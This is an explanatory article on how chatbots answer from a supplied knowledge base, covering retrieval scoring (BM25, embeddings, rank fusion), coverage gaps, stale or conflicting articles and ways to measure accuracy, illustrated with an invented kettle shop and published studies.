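# Chatbots that answer from a supplied knowledge base: coverage gaps, wrong matches and confident errors

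## How a knowledge-base chatbot answers a question

A knowledge-base chatbot answers questions in ordinary language from a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, that its owner supplies. Companies use these chatbots for customer support, and public bodies and specialist organisations use them to answer questions from guidance, manuals and case files. Most current ones contain a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes a reply by making that prediction over and over.

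Almost anyone can supply the knowledge base. Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells a support bot called Fin, and Sher's *Fin AI Agent explained* lists help-centre articles, internal support content, PDFs and web pages among the material clients can give it. Britain's Government Digital Service offered its chatbot to users of the government's phone app as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance (*GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the American counterpart, America.gov, draws on more than 29,000 official sources. On a smaller scale, a member of a business or education workspace can attach files to a custom version of ChatGPT, up to the limit of 20 given in OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, and have a specialist chatbot the same afternoon.

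Owners have decent reasons to expect the knowledge base to keep a chatbot's answers accurate. A language model on its own answers from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which probably lacks a shop's returns policy or includes an old version. Editing an article is also much easier than retraining a model. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, avoided retraining because support knowledge changes too quickly for it. The Government Digital Service reached the same view in *GOV.UK Chat* about a site with over 700,000 pages and constant updates. A chatbot can also link to the article it used, so the reader can check the answer.

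Vendors go further, with Sher telling owners that Fin "generates a response that avoids hallucinations", meaning false or unsupported statements that a model delivers with confidence. The British government is more careful. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that the chatbot answers only from GOV.UK guidance but can still hallucinate, and that they should double-check its answers. That caution looks right, since the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that assessed accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, which still leaves about one answer in ten inaccurate.

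### From stored replies to written ones

The first chatbots had no knowledge base. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum released at MIT in 1966, matched patterns in what the user typed and replied by filling in templates. Scripted support bots work in much the same way, using replies that people wrote.

FAQ matching let users phrase questions freely but gave only fixed replies. Burke, Hammond and colleagues described a system that compared a user's question with entries in FAQ files and returned an existing answer. They contrasted this with AI systems that generate new answers (*Natural Language Processing in the FAQ Finder System*, abstract in *Natural Language Processing for the World Wide Web*, 1997). *Automated FAQ Answering* describes a similar program that also saved each request so that its owners could analyze what people were asking.

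By 2019 the matching had become far more sophisticated, but the replies were still stored ones. *FAQ Retrieval using Query-Question Similarity and BERT-Based Query-Answer Relevance* (Sakata, Shibata and colleagues, 2019) describes a matcher built for the Japanese city of Amagasaki, whose website had 1,786 question-and-answer pairs. In a test on 627 questions from crowd workers, it ranked a related pair first for 61.2% of them and placed one in the top five for 84.1%. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, since a pair that merely shared the question's topic counted as related. One question was where to renew a licence. A word-based matcher returned the entry on licences for medical staff, a neural one returned an entry on renewing a bus ticket, and only the two combined ranked the entry on driving licences first.

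With stored replies, a resident who asks about a licence and gets a paragraph about bus tickets can see that something has gone wrong, and somebody at city hall wrote every sentence of that paragraph. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. RAG answers fit the question, but they lose both of these advantages.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the design. They joined a language model with 400 million parameters to an index of Wikipedia in 21 million pieces of 100 words each. For a question x, their system fetched the k best-matching passages (five or ten of them in training) and computed the probability of an answer y as a weighted sum:

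p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the fetched passages z. The first factor measures how well a passage matches the question, and the second is the probability that the language model writes y given the question and that passage. Owners like this design because they can update the answers by swapping in a newer index, without retraining.

The second factor also causes the trouble, because it does not fall to zero when the passage lacks y. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, the system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the fetched passages contained it. A program that could only copy text from the passages would have scored 0. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, which was reasonable when the goal was a higher score on general-knowledge questions. But it matters more to a shop owner that about 88% of the answers in those cases were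 wrong.

### One question, step by step

Take an invented online shop, Pellow Kettles, whose help centre has five short articles:

- **Delivery.** Orders to mainland Britain cost £4 to send and arrive in three to five working days.
- **Returns.** A customer can send back an unused item within 30 days of delivery for a full refund.
- **Warranty.** The shop repairs or replaces a kettle that develops a fault within two years of delivery. It needs the order number.
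- **Descaling.** How to remove limescale, and how often.
- **Changing an order.** A customer can change or cancel an order until the shop dispatches it.

Pellow Kettles also sells gift cards, but nobody has written an article about them.

Before any customer asks a question, software extracts the text of the articles, splits it into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector for storage in a database. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes these steps in the form of RAG common today. A chunk is the piece of an article that the search step returns. Its length is adjustable, and the default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* is 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring chunks overlap by 400 tokens, so a rule that crosses a boundary may still appear whole in one of them. Pellow's articles are shorter than 800 tokens,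 so each becomes a single chunk. In the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the engineers instead split pages into coherent sections and keep the headings attached.

A vector here is a list of numbers, 256 by default in OpenAI's *File Search*. A separate embedding model produces it, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

Now a customer types: "My kettle died after four months. Can I get my money back?" The embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the retriever, the component that ranks chunks by how well they match a question, sorts the five chunks. Many systems add a keyword search and then re-rank the combined results; OpenAI and LinkedIn both do. The Government Digital Service also weights results by type of document, to bring current guidance up the list. Suppose that Pellow's bot keeps the top two chunks, and that these are Warranty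 and, because of "money back", Returns. (OpenAI's default allows up to 20 chunks, which would let through the whole help centre, and then the search would hardly matter. Over 80,000 pages it matters a great deal.)

A search like this nearly always returns something. OpenAI's default minimum score is 0, so a question about gift cards would probably still bring up two useless chunks.

The software then assembles the prompt, the text that the language model receives. It contains the owner's instructions (answer only from these passages, name the article), the two chunks and the customer's question. The model has sufficient context if the chunks contain enough to answer the question, as they do here. It writes: "We repair or replace any kettle that develops a fault within two years, so yours is covered. Please send us your order number. We can only give refunds on unused items within 30 days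 of delivery."

The model wrote that reply, not anyone at Pellow Kettles. It combined two articles and applied a two-year rule to a four-month-old kettle, and an FAQ matcher could have done neither. Because the model writes its own replies, it could also have added that repairs usually take a week, which no article mentions.

In a newer design that engineers call agentic RAG, the language model can use search as a tool, and its output determines when a search runs and how the query is worded. LinkedIn's support agent works this way. GOV.UK Chat uses a similar mechanism to separate greetings and requests for advice from questions that GOV.UK content can answer. A bot may also decline, telling the customer that the answer is not available, or make a hand-off, passing the conversation to a human agent.

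### Grounded is not the same as correct

An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support every claim in it. A claim they do not support is called unsupported, whether or not it is true. Suppose Pellow Kettles cut its warranty to one year last month and forgot to edit the article. The reply above would still be fully grounded, but the same promise would mislead a customer with an eighteen-month-old kettle. The line about repairs taking a week would be unsupported even if it were true.

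Published error rates often measure only one of these properties. Wang and colleagues count a reply as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim not attributable to the retrieved articles. They ran each of 100 past support interactions several times and used another language model as the judge. Plain RAG hallucinated in 5.3% of replies. Their full agent, which was constrained to write from retrieved content and not from what the model learned in training, hallucinated in under 0.1%.

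That is a large drop in unsupported claims, but it doesn't measure whether the articles are out of date. A grounded reply can also be incomplete. By the same judge's count, only 87.8% of the full agent's replies addressed every part of the customer's question. The Government Digital Service scores groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness separately, which seems like the right approach.

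### Four outcomes

Leaving aside whether the articles are true, the knowledge base either contains the answer to a question or does not, and the bot either answers or declines.

| | The bot answers | The bot declines |
|---|---|---|
| **The articles contain the answer** | Helpful, unless the search or the model slips | Over-refusal: the customer leaves without an answer that the shop had written down |
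| **The articles lack the answer** | Unsupported claim, true only by luck | The right response, though the customer still needs help from somewhere |

A coverage gap is a question that users ask and whose answer is wholly or partly missing from the knowledge base. For example, Pellow Kettles sells gift cards, but its knowledge base doesn't say so. If a customer asks about them, the bot might say it has no information, which is true but not very helpful. Or it might reply, "No, we don't sell gift cards," and lose the shop a sale. This second reply is a premise denial, an unsupported assertion that the thing in question does not exist.

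An owner can use such gaps to test the bot. Someone at the shop who knows that no article mentions gift cards can ask about them and see which column the reply fits. A test question whose answer is known to be absent is called a canary question.

A request for help with a tax return, by contrast, is an out-of-scope question, one that the service is not meant to answer whatever the knowledge base contains. For both kinds of question, the Government Digital Service's rule is that a partial reply that admits its limits, or no answer at all, is better than misleading information.

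The table does not show the case where the article exists but the retriever misses it. The model then has the wrong chunks in its prompt, just as it would if the owner had never written the article, and on that evidence it should decline to answer. To the customer, who could have found the article by scrolling, this is an over-refusal.

### What the steps multiply to

Each step can fail, and the losses compound. Suppose that Pellow Kettles gets 1,000 questions in a month, that its articles cover 80% of them, that the retriever finds the right passage for 91% of the covered ones, and that the model uses the right passage correctly 95% of the time. The share of correct answers is

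0.80 × 0.91 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69

so about 692 customers get a correct answer. The other 308 divide as follows: 200 asked something that the articles do not cover, 72 asked something covered that the search missed, and 36 ran into a model that had the right passage and misused it.

The three rates are made up but plausible. Sakata and colleagues collected 990 questions for Amagasaki and found a relevant entry for 784 of them, or 79%. The 91% is higher than the 84.1% their matcher achieved for the top five, though that was in 2019. The 5% of misused passages is close to LinkedIn's 5.3% for plain RAG, though LinkedIn counted a somewhat different failure.

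For 272 of the 308 the model has no adequate passage in front of it, so what those customers experience depends on what the bot does without one. Three versions of the Pellow bot, identical in every other respect, show the range:

| What the bot does with the 272 | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all of them, wrongly | 692 | 308 | 0 | 69% |
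| Declines half | 692 | 172 | 136 | 80% |
| Declines all | 692 | 36 | 272 | 95% |

All three bots have the same overall accuracy, 69%, so an owner who tracks only that number cannot tell them apart. A customer would quickly notice the difference, because the first bot is wrong nearly a third of the time and does not indicate which answers are wrong.

The arithmetic assumes that a bot with the right passage never declines to answer and that a bot without it never guesses correctly. Real bots sometimes decline even with the right passage, especially after their owners have pushed them to be careful. If the bot in the first row guessed correctly 11.8% of the time, as the system of Lewis and colleagues did, it would gain about 32 correct answers and still give 276 wrong ones. In practice it would probably guess correctly less often, because Wikipedia facts appear throughout a model's training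 text and Pellow's gift-card rules do not.

The product also shows which improvement would help most. A language model that never misused a passage would raise the 692 to 728, and a perfect retriever would raise it to 760. Writing enough articles to cover 90% of questions instead of 80% would raise it to 778, without any change to the search or the model. Intercom's *Add your support content for Fin* accordingly tells owners to keep their articles comprehensive and up to date.

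## What the article collection leaves out

In the Pellow Kettles calculation, writing more articles added more correct answers than a perfect search or a perfect language model would have. To write them, an owner needs to know what is missing. The easiest gap to describe is a topic with no article, but articles can also omit an exception, go out of date or contradict each other, and staff may follow rules that nobody wrote down. Some omissions are deliberate. For example, the Government Digital Service filters GOV.UK's content before its chatbot can search it.

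### How articles fall short

Pellow's gift cards are the simplest case. Neither chunk the search returns is about them, so the model's prompt at least contains evidence that the answer is missing.

When an article omits an exception, the chatbot can give a wrong answer without any sign that information is missing. Suppose a shop engraves kettles with names and doesn't take engraved ones back, but its Returns article doesn't mention this because the writer didn't think of engraving. A customer who asks about returning an engraved kettle gets a wrong reply, even though the chatbot found the right article and reported it accurately.

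Sometimes the exception exists but is just outside the chunk. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, point out that policies often give a general rule in one clause and the exception in the next. Their software, which searches sets of policies for contradictions, raised 29 false alarms when it checked suspect clauses in isolation and five when it also read the surrounding text.

Pellow's outdated article still lists a two-year warranty, and the language model has no other information to check it against. On public matters such as medicine or law, what the model learned in training may be more current than the article, but an outdated document can still override it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this in *Stale-Document Poisoning* with 317 cases of real changes in official guidance, legal doctrine, software or platform rules. They asked a model each question without any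 document, kept the questions it got right, and then asked those again with one superseded document in the prompt. The document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama and 37% of those from Qwen, two families of openly available models. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

The models were given an instruction close to the one owners give their chatbots when they tell them to answer only from the articles. This works well when the article is current, and the models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials. Using a stronger model does not seem to solve the problem of outdated articles. In a stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right unaided.

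Putting dates on articles helps less than an owner might expect. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old guidance fixed and moved only the supposed date of the answer from before the change to after it. The answers shifted little. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. For Pellow, a line giving the day the two-year warranty ended would probably help more than a "last updated" stamp.

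Articles often start to disagree when someone leaves an update half finished. Suppose someone at Pellow writes a Christmas gift guide that allows 14 days for returns, and nobody checks it against the Returns article, which allows 30. Sami and colleagues count two rules as conflicting only if some situation falls under both and no single course of action can satisfy both. Pellow's rules conflict for a customer who wants to return a gift on day 20. A 14-day rule for gift cards and a 30-day rule for kettles would not conflict, because no purchase falls under both.

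When two articles give conflicting rules, a chatbot may receive only one of them in its prompt. A reply based only on a gift guide, for example, can be confident and faithful to its source yet contradict what the next customer is told. The same problem occurs when an old version of an article stays in the collection beside the new one. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), when a policy changes from 30 days to 60, the two versions match a customer's question almost equally well, so which one the search ranks higher is close to luck.

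Real collections contain such conflicts, but it is hard to say how many. Checking by hand is impractical beyond a few pages, since the 1,755 clauses in one local government's staff policies form about 1.5 million pairs. Software by Sami and colleagues found three contradictions in a Florida university's employment regulations and two in a US defence personnel manual, all of which they confirmed against the originals. *Privacy Washing* (2026) reports a much higher rate for companies' privacy policies. Of the 142 companies that reached its judging panel, 57 (40%) had at least one confirmed contradiction within their own policy. But most of those 142 reached the panel because software had flagged something. If the 96 companies that did not reach the panel are included, the confirmed share is 24%, though the software may have missed contradictions in some of those 96.

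Last, the collection leaves out what staff know but never wrote down. The Warranty article requires the order number, but Pellow's two support people have for years accepted a bank statement from anyone who has lost the email. The bot will turn those customers away because it follows the article, which everyone in the office knows not to apply strictly.

### A support queue at Amazon

*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes an attempt to find and repair such gaps in a working service, the Amazon support queue for an internal tool that analyses A/B tests (experiments that show different users different versions of a product). For 43 days, an agent built on a language model drafted an answer to each incoming ticket using only the tool's documentation. Its drafts went to the engineer on duty, who then dealt with the customer. The agent processed 499 tickets, and the system logged 92 gaps in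 the documentation.

For easy questions, the arrangement worked as intended. One user asked why an experiment showed no traffic before a certain date. The agent found in the documentation that traffic had been set to start gradually, and the engineer gave the same answer.

Another user reported that a long-running analysis job had vanished from the portal. Drawing on the documentation, the agent's draft suggested that an automated process might have replaced the job or that the default view might be hiding it. Neither explanation was right. A scheduled maintenance patch had reset the computer in the middle of the job, and the restarted job ran into a time limit that no document mentioned. The engineer knew this and told the user.

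Masoero calls the draft coherent and grounded, and the agent probably couldn't have done better with the text it had, apart from admitting doubt. The documentation supported the general point that jobs can disappear in those two ways, but it had no information about what had happened to this job. Support bots are often in this position because they have to answer questions about a customer's own case from articles about cases in general.

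Another program then compared the two replies, picked out the time limit as the missing fact and logged it. A drafting agent could write an addition to the documentation in under five minutes, and a person had to approve it before it went in.

Only some of the 92 gaps came from comparisons like this one. Reviewing tickets that engineers had already resolved produced 34. Another 28 came from live triage, where the agent fills in a form for each ticket that includes a field for gaps. An agent that invented questions on topics no customer had raised found six, the live comparison step found two, and one came from a person. Nobody recorded the source of the other 21. Another program, meant to catch code changes that made the documentation wrong, found none, but it could only monitor code that someone had linked to a document.

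More than nine in ten gaps were topics with no documentation. The rest were outdated, contradictory or vague passages and broken links. This split may reflect the method as much as the collection, because an engineer's reply reveals a missing fact more readily than a conflict between two articles. Masoero also warns that other services may have a different mix of gaps.

To measure accuracy, Masoero took 192 tickets that had both an agent's reply and an engineer's, and had a language model break the agent's replies into 1,121 separate claims. Three other models, from different developers, then compared each claim with what the engineer had written, and the majority decided:

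| Verdict on the agent's claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| The engineer's reply supports it | 245 |
| The engineer's reply contradicts it | 57 |
| The engineer's reply does not address it | 813 |
| The three graders all disagreed | 6 |

The headline accuracy of 81.1% covers only the 302 claims that could be checked, of which 245 were correct. Nearly three-quarters of what the agent wrote went unchecked because engineers write short replies. Counting all the unchecked claims as errors would give an accuracy of 21.9%, which is surely too low, but the true figure is unknown.

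The measured accuracy also depends on the graders, which were unanimous on only 39% of the claims they marked as contradicted. Masoero also ran a fourth model, from the same developer as the agent's own, but left it out of the headline result because it might favour the agent. It was stricter than the panel, marking 279 claims correct and 164 wrong, which would put accuracy at 63%. The only human check was Masoero's own relabelling of a small sample, which agreed with the panel only fairly well on correctness.

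Masoero tested whether filling gaps in the documentation improved the agent's answers. The test used 35 gaps where the agent had reported medium or low confidence in its original answer. The same agent answered the same tickets again from the updated documentation, and graders who did not know which answer was which preferred the newer one in 25 cases (71.4%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Masoero's own blind check gave 74.3%.

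In one case, a user asked why the tool's variance estimates were more cautious than another system's. The agent replied that it had no source explaining the difference and passed the question to an expert. Someone then added a technical paper on the subject to the collection. When a related question came in, the agent, with the same model and instructions, cited the paper and explained that the caution was deliberate.

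The agent may simply have searched better the second time and found a page that had been there all along. Masoero argues that the documentation was always changed after the gap was discovered, but the evidence for this is the edit history, and only seven of the 92 gaps have an edit tagged to them. The tracker lists all 92 as fixed, most of them in a single batch at the end. The test also reused the ticket that had exposed the gap, so it cannot show whether repairs help when another customer asks a slightly different question. Nobody timed the reviewers, so it is unclear whether the system saves any work.

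### Do human replies reveal the gaps?

The Amazon method assumes that when a human's reply differs from the bot's, the documentation lacks something. D'Antonio and Xie (2025) state this assumption openly in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*. Their agent at Amazon Web Services worked on 232 incidents over 17 weeks. In the later phase, it also compared its first assessment of each incident with the eventual fix and proposed edits to the runbooks, which are step-by-step guides for dealing with faults. Their engineers had complained that there was too little documentation and that it was poorly organised and too vague, so the assumption was at least plausible there. But in both phases the engineers made fewer documentation changes than they received tickets, and updating the documentation ranked well below fixing current faults.

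Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the premise directly in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. They studied customer support for a bank's referral programme, which gives customers bonuses for inviting friends. They split 2,760 replies by human staff into 8,680 factual claims, then used a program built on GPT-5.2 to look for each claim in the knowledge base and the customer records the bot can access. The program found full support for 74.8% of the claims.

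Under the Amazon method, the remaining 2,190 or so differences would count as gaps. About 1,130 of them concerned a particular customer's records, such as which application a question was about or when a bonus was due. No article could supply those, and the remedy is better access to the data. About 580 were general rules or instructions that the articles lacked. The last 480 or so were about how the service handles cases, for instance whether staff can reconsider a decision. An editor could add the last two kinds to the articles, and together they make up roughly half of the unsupported claims.

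Even that half is probably an overcount. Stoianov and colleagues tuned the checker to miss as little as possible, and on 100 test examples it caught 90% of the real problems, but a third of its alarms were false. If that rate held for every category, about 700 of the 1,060 claims that looked fixable would be genuine, or 8% of everything the staff said. Sometimes the checker missed a fact that was in the knowledge base. Occasionally the human was wrong, in no more than about 5% of the cases reviewed by hand.

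When the premise does hold, the checker's finds are useful. Staff were telling customers that a promotion's status updates within 96 hours after they meet its conditions. The checker did not find that rule in the articles, and an editor added it. As with Pellow's bank statement, everyone who answered the phone knew the rule, but the bot had no way to learn it.

*SkillEvo* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical support system for Tencent Cloud that sorts failures by cause. When its agent fails on a ticket that a human has handled, another program decides whether the cause was missing knowledge, a limit on what the agent can do (such as a missing permission or tool), or a faulty test. The system edits its documents only when knowledge was missing. Yan, Chen and colleagues argue that editing them in the other cases doesn't fix the problem and leaves the documents bloated and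 in conflict with one another. Repeated editing also tends to replace specific figures and version numbers with vague statements, which creates new gaps. However, the paper also describes every escalated ticket in its data as a knowledge gap, which contradicts its own sorting step.

When the bot's answer differs from a human's, an editor has good reason to look at the article, but counting these differences is a poor way to estimate how many articles are missing. In 84% of the graded pairs in the Amazon results, for example, the engineer raised a correct point that the agent had left out. These points were typically about permissions, escalations and the state of the system that day, and much of that does not belong in an article.

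The method also misses customers who believe a wrong answer and leave, because no human ever replies to them. If the chatbot wrongly tells a Pellow customer that engraved kettles are refundable, and the customer believes it, the shop will learn of the error only when the customer sends the kettle back.

### A collection with the faults built in

Nobody has a complete list of what a real collection lacks, so nobody can say what share of the gaps these methods find. Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *AvalancheBench*, where one task simulates the support operation of a fictional software company. They decided the facts about the company before generating its documents, so they know exactly what is missing.

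The firm's customers have 14 recurring problems, and the key fact for each is in a single document. Kłeczek and colleagues surrounded those documents with partial, outdated and conflicting versions of the same guidance, and made 12% of the collection about a similar product. Support tickets cite the wrong document 16% of the time. Customers also describe the same problem differently over time. People stuck in a login loop write about "SMS fallback" before a software release and about a "backup code loop" after it. An auditor who treats these as two problems will miscount from then on.

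A collection can also fall short when key facts appear only in a scan, chart, diagram or screenshot, because software that extracts only the text would miss them. A small business could easily run into this. If Pellow's descaling article were a photograph of the printed leaflet, the bot might have nothing on descaling.

To audit this collection, an agent receives the tickets, the documents and a written policy for ranking repairs. It has to state the 14 facts, find the problems with no approved documentation and recommend what to fix first. Language models graded the audits. Five combinations of model and agent software, using GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, had average scores between 0.755 and 0.861 out of 1. Their average cost per audit ranged from $14 to $35.

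The agents' results are useful but need checking. When asked which problems had no approved documentation, in several runs the agents named the two that lacked it but added two that had it. When the agents had to find tickets that cited a document for the wrong problem, all four combinations that the researchers analysed in detail took a shortcut and matched reference codes and keywords. This missed the most common mistake, citing a document about a similar product, because the title of such a document matches the customer's problem.

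In the simulated firm, 48% of tickets about undocumented problems are escalated to engineering, compared with 8% of tickets about partly documented ones. The designers chose these rates to reflect how they think missing documentation affects support, so the rates are not evidence of how a missing article affects any live service.

### Estimating coverage from real questions

To find out how much is missing, an owner can start with the questions the bot declined. *CHOIR* (2025) describes a chatbot for university research labs that declines when the lab's documents don't cover a question and shows related passages instead, which makes gaps visible to whoever maintains the documents. Reviewing declined questions takes very little effort, but it would not reveal the vanished analysis job, because the agent answered instead of declining.

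A random sample catches both kinds. The support industry has long had a manual version of this check, described in the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Analyzing New vs Known*. Two or three experts draw a random 10 to 20% of the cases closed in the last 30 to 60 days and check whether a correct article already existed for each. An optional category, "known but not captured", covers answers that staff know but haven't written down. Sorting the cases takes four to six hours.

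To measure coverage, a chatbot's owner should sample the questions that customers typed to the bot rather than closed support cases. Closed cases are mostly questions that customers couldn't settle by themselves, so they would make coverage look worse than it is.

Suppose that Pellow Kettles takes 150 of last month's 1,000 questions, and the two support people sort them like this:

| What they found | Questions |
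|---|---|
| Current articles answer it in full | 117 |
| An article deals with it but omits a condition or exception | 11 |
| The only relevant article is outdated or contradicts another | 7 |
| No article, though staff know the answer | 9 |
| No article, and staff would have to find out | 6 |

Estimated coverage is 117 out of 150, or 78%. A different 150 questions would have given a slightly different figure, so the estimate needs a margin. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute, recommends Wilson's formula, in which p is the share observed, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

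(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.78 and n = 150, the formula gives (0.793 ± 0.068) / 1.026, so true coverage is probably between 71% and 84%. If the search still succeeds 91% of the time and the model 95%, probably between 611 and 725 of Pellow's 1,000 customers get a correct answer. Halving the width of the coverage range would take four times as many questions, or 600.

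The more familiar formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result here but is unreliable when p is close to 0% or 100%. If Pellow checked 30 questions and found all of them covered, that formula would give 100% with no margin of error. Wilson's formula would give 89% to 100%, so as many as one question in nine could still lack an answer.

The margin of error covers only sampling error, not mistakes by reviewers who see an article on the right topic and mark the question as covered without checking that the article answers it. If the two support people disagree about ten of the 150 questions, the estimate can move by up to 6.7 points, as much as it can from sampling error. It helps to have them sort the questions separately and then compare results.

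A sample is also a poor way to find gaps that matter but seldom come up. A question that one customer in 500 asks has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 150. The shop shouldn't rely on a sample to catch a question such as whether a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use. Somebody should go through the product list and put such questions to the bot directly, much as the Amazon system invented questions that no customer had asked.

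## How a question is matched to the wrong article, and what follows

An article helps a customer only if the search step finds it. Suppose that Pellow Kettles also runs a small shop in Falmouth, which clears old stock in a January sale. Customers there can exchange a sale item within 14 days but can't get a refund. The staff know this rule but left it out of the help centre, which they wrote for people who order online. A shop customer asks the chatbot, "Can I return a sale kettle I bought in your shop?"

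The bot should decline to answer or hand the customer over to someone in Falmouth. But the search will probably rank the Returns article first, which offers a full refund within 30 days of delivery, and the model may then promise a refund that the shop won't give.

### Scoring a match

The customer-support system in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) and the enterprise system in *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) both combine BM25, a keyword score, with a comparison of vectors.

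BM25 adds up a contribution from each word that the question q shares with the chunk d:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/A))

The sum runs over the words t in the question. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and A is the average length. The constant k₁, often 1.2, makes each repetition of a word count for less, and b, often 0.75, offsets the advantage that long chunks have. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. With N chunks in the collection, n of which contain the word,

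IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

For the Falmouth question, the software would typically drop common words such as "can" and treat "returns" and "return" as the same word. That leaves "return", "sale", "kettle", "bought" and "shop". To keep the sums short, suppose Pellow's five articles are equally long and use each of these words once or not at all. The long fraction then equals 1, and an article's score is the sum of the IDF weights of the words it shares with the question.

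"Return" occurs in one article, so it weighs ln(1 + 4.5/1.5) = 1.39. "Kettle" occurs in Warranty and Descaling, and "shop" in Warranty and Changing an order, so each weighs ln(1 + 3.5/2.5) = 0.88. Warranty therefore scores about 1.75 and Returns scores 1.39. Warranty ranks above Returns partly because it contains "shop", which in that article just means the company.

The words "sale" and "bought" appear in no article, so they add nothing to any score and don't affect the ranking, even though "sale" changes the correct answer.

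Embeddings catch similar meanings in different words. The retriever usually compares the question's vector a with a chunk's vector b by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with a plain meaning of its own, but this example uses three invented ones that represent how much a text concerns undoing a purchase, faults, and buying in person. The Falmouth question might be (4, 1, 2), Returns (5, 1, 0), Changing an order (3, 0, 0) and Warranty (2, 4, 0). The question's similarity to Returns is 21 / (√21 · √26) = 0.90. Its similarity to Changing an order is 0.87, and to Warranty 0.59.

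If the customer had not mentioned the shop, the question would be (4, 1, 0) and would match Returns almost perfectly, at 1.00. Mentioning the shop makes Returns the wrong article but lowers its score by only a tenth of a point, so Returns still ranks first.

BM25 scores have no upper limit and cosines stop at 1, so adding them directly makes little sense. A common solution, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only each chunk's position in the two lists:

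RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d)

The sum runs over the lists, and k is usually 60. For Pellow's top three articles this gives:

| Article | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 |
| Warranty | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323 |
| Changing an order | 3 (tied) | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |

A bot that keeps two chunks will pass Returns and Warranty to the model. Neither has the answer.

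### Why something always comes back

The highest possible fused score with two lists is 2/61, or 0.0328. A chunk that ranks first in both lists gets that score whether it fully answers the question or is only the least unrelated of the five. If a customer asks about gift cards, some article may well score 0.0328 even if no article covers them, so an owner can't use the fused score to tell when the collection has no answer.

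Cosine similarity does keep some measure of how close the match is, so an owner can set a minimum score, but it is hard to know where to set it. The Returns article scored 0.90 on a question it doesn't answer, and a question about a covered topic could easily score less if the customer words it unusually. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026), a study of search over tables, calls this the semantic-answerability gap, in which a text closely resembles a question without supporting any answer to it. A minimum that works for one collection may also fail on another. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) tested one method of predicting whether passages could answer a question, and the predictions were worse on web snippets than on Wikipedia text.

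A link under a reply shows only that the search returned something, though customers may take it as proof that the reply is right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested two commercial products, CustomGPT.ai and Gemini, on 3,000 answers each. Leaving aside canary questions, wrong answers were rare, at 64 and 70 respectively. But 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved passages. In a pilot run, the retrieved text contained the right answer in a third of one product's failures, so the search was not always at fault.

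### How often the right text reaches the model

The best public measurements for a real help centre come from Wix, whose software people use to build websites. In *WixQA*, Cohen, Burg and colleagues (2025) released Wix's 6,221 English help articles with three sets of questions. Wix users wrote 200 of the questions, and support experts answered them from the articles. Another 200 came from users' conversations with Wix's chatbot, which a language model condensed into single questions and experts checked. GPT-4o wrote the largest set, with one question from each article.

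Cohen and colleagues ran a BM25 search and an embedding search called E5, and kept the top five results from each. GPT-4o then judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the essential information in the reference answer those results contained:

| Source of the questions | BM25 | E5 embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Users, with answers by experts | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Conversations with the chatbot | 0.55 | 0.67 |
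| GPT-4o, from the articles | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Experts had answered the users' questions from these same articles, and a filter had removed conversation questions that the articles couldn't answer. So the shortfall is mostly a search failure, not a coverage gap.

The last row suggests that testing a chatbot on generated questions, the cheapest way to get thousands of them, can make its search look better than it is. A question that a model writes from an article tends to borrow the article's words and, in this set, always needs only that article, so it is by design the kind that search handles best. The conversation questions were the hardest and also the shortest, with a median of 12 tokens, against 19 for the users' questions and 24 for the generated ones. Short questions may give the search less to work with, though three sets are too few to be sure.

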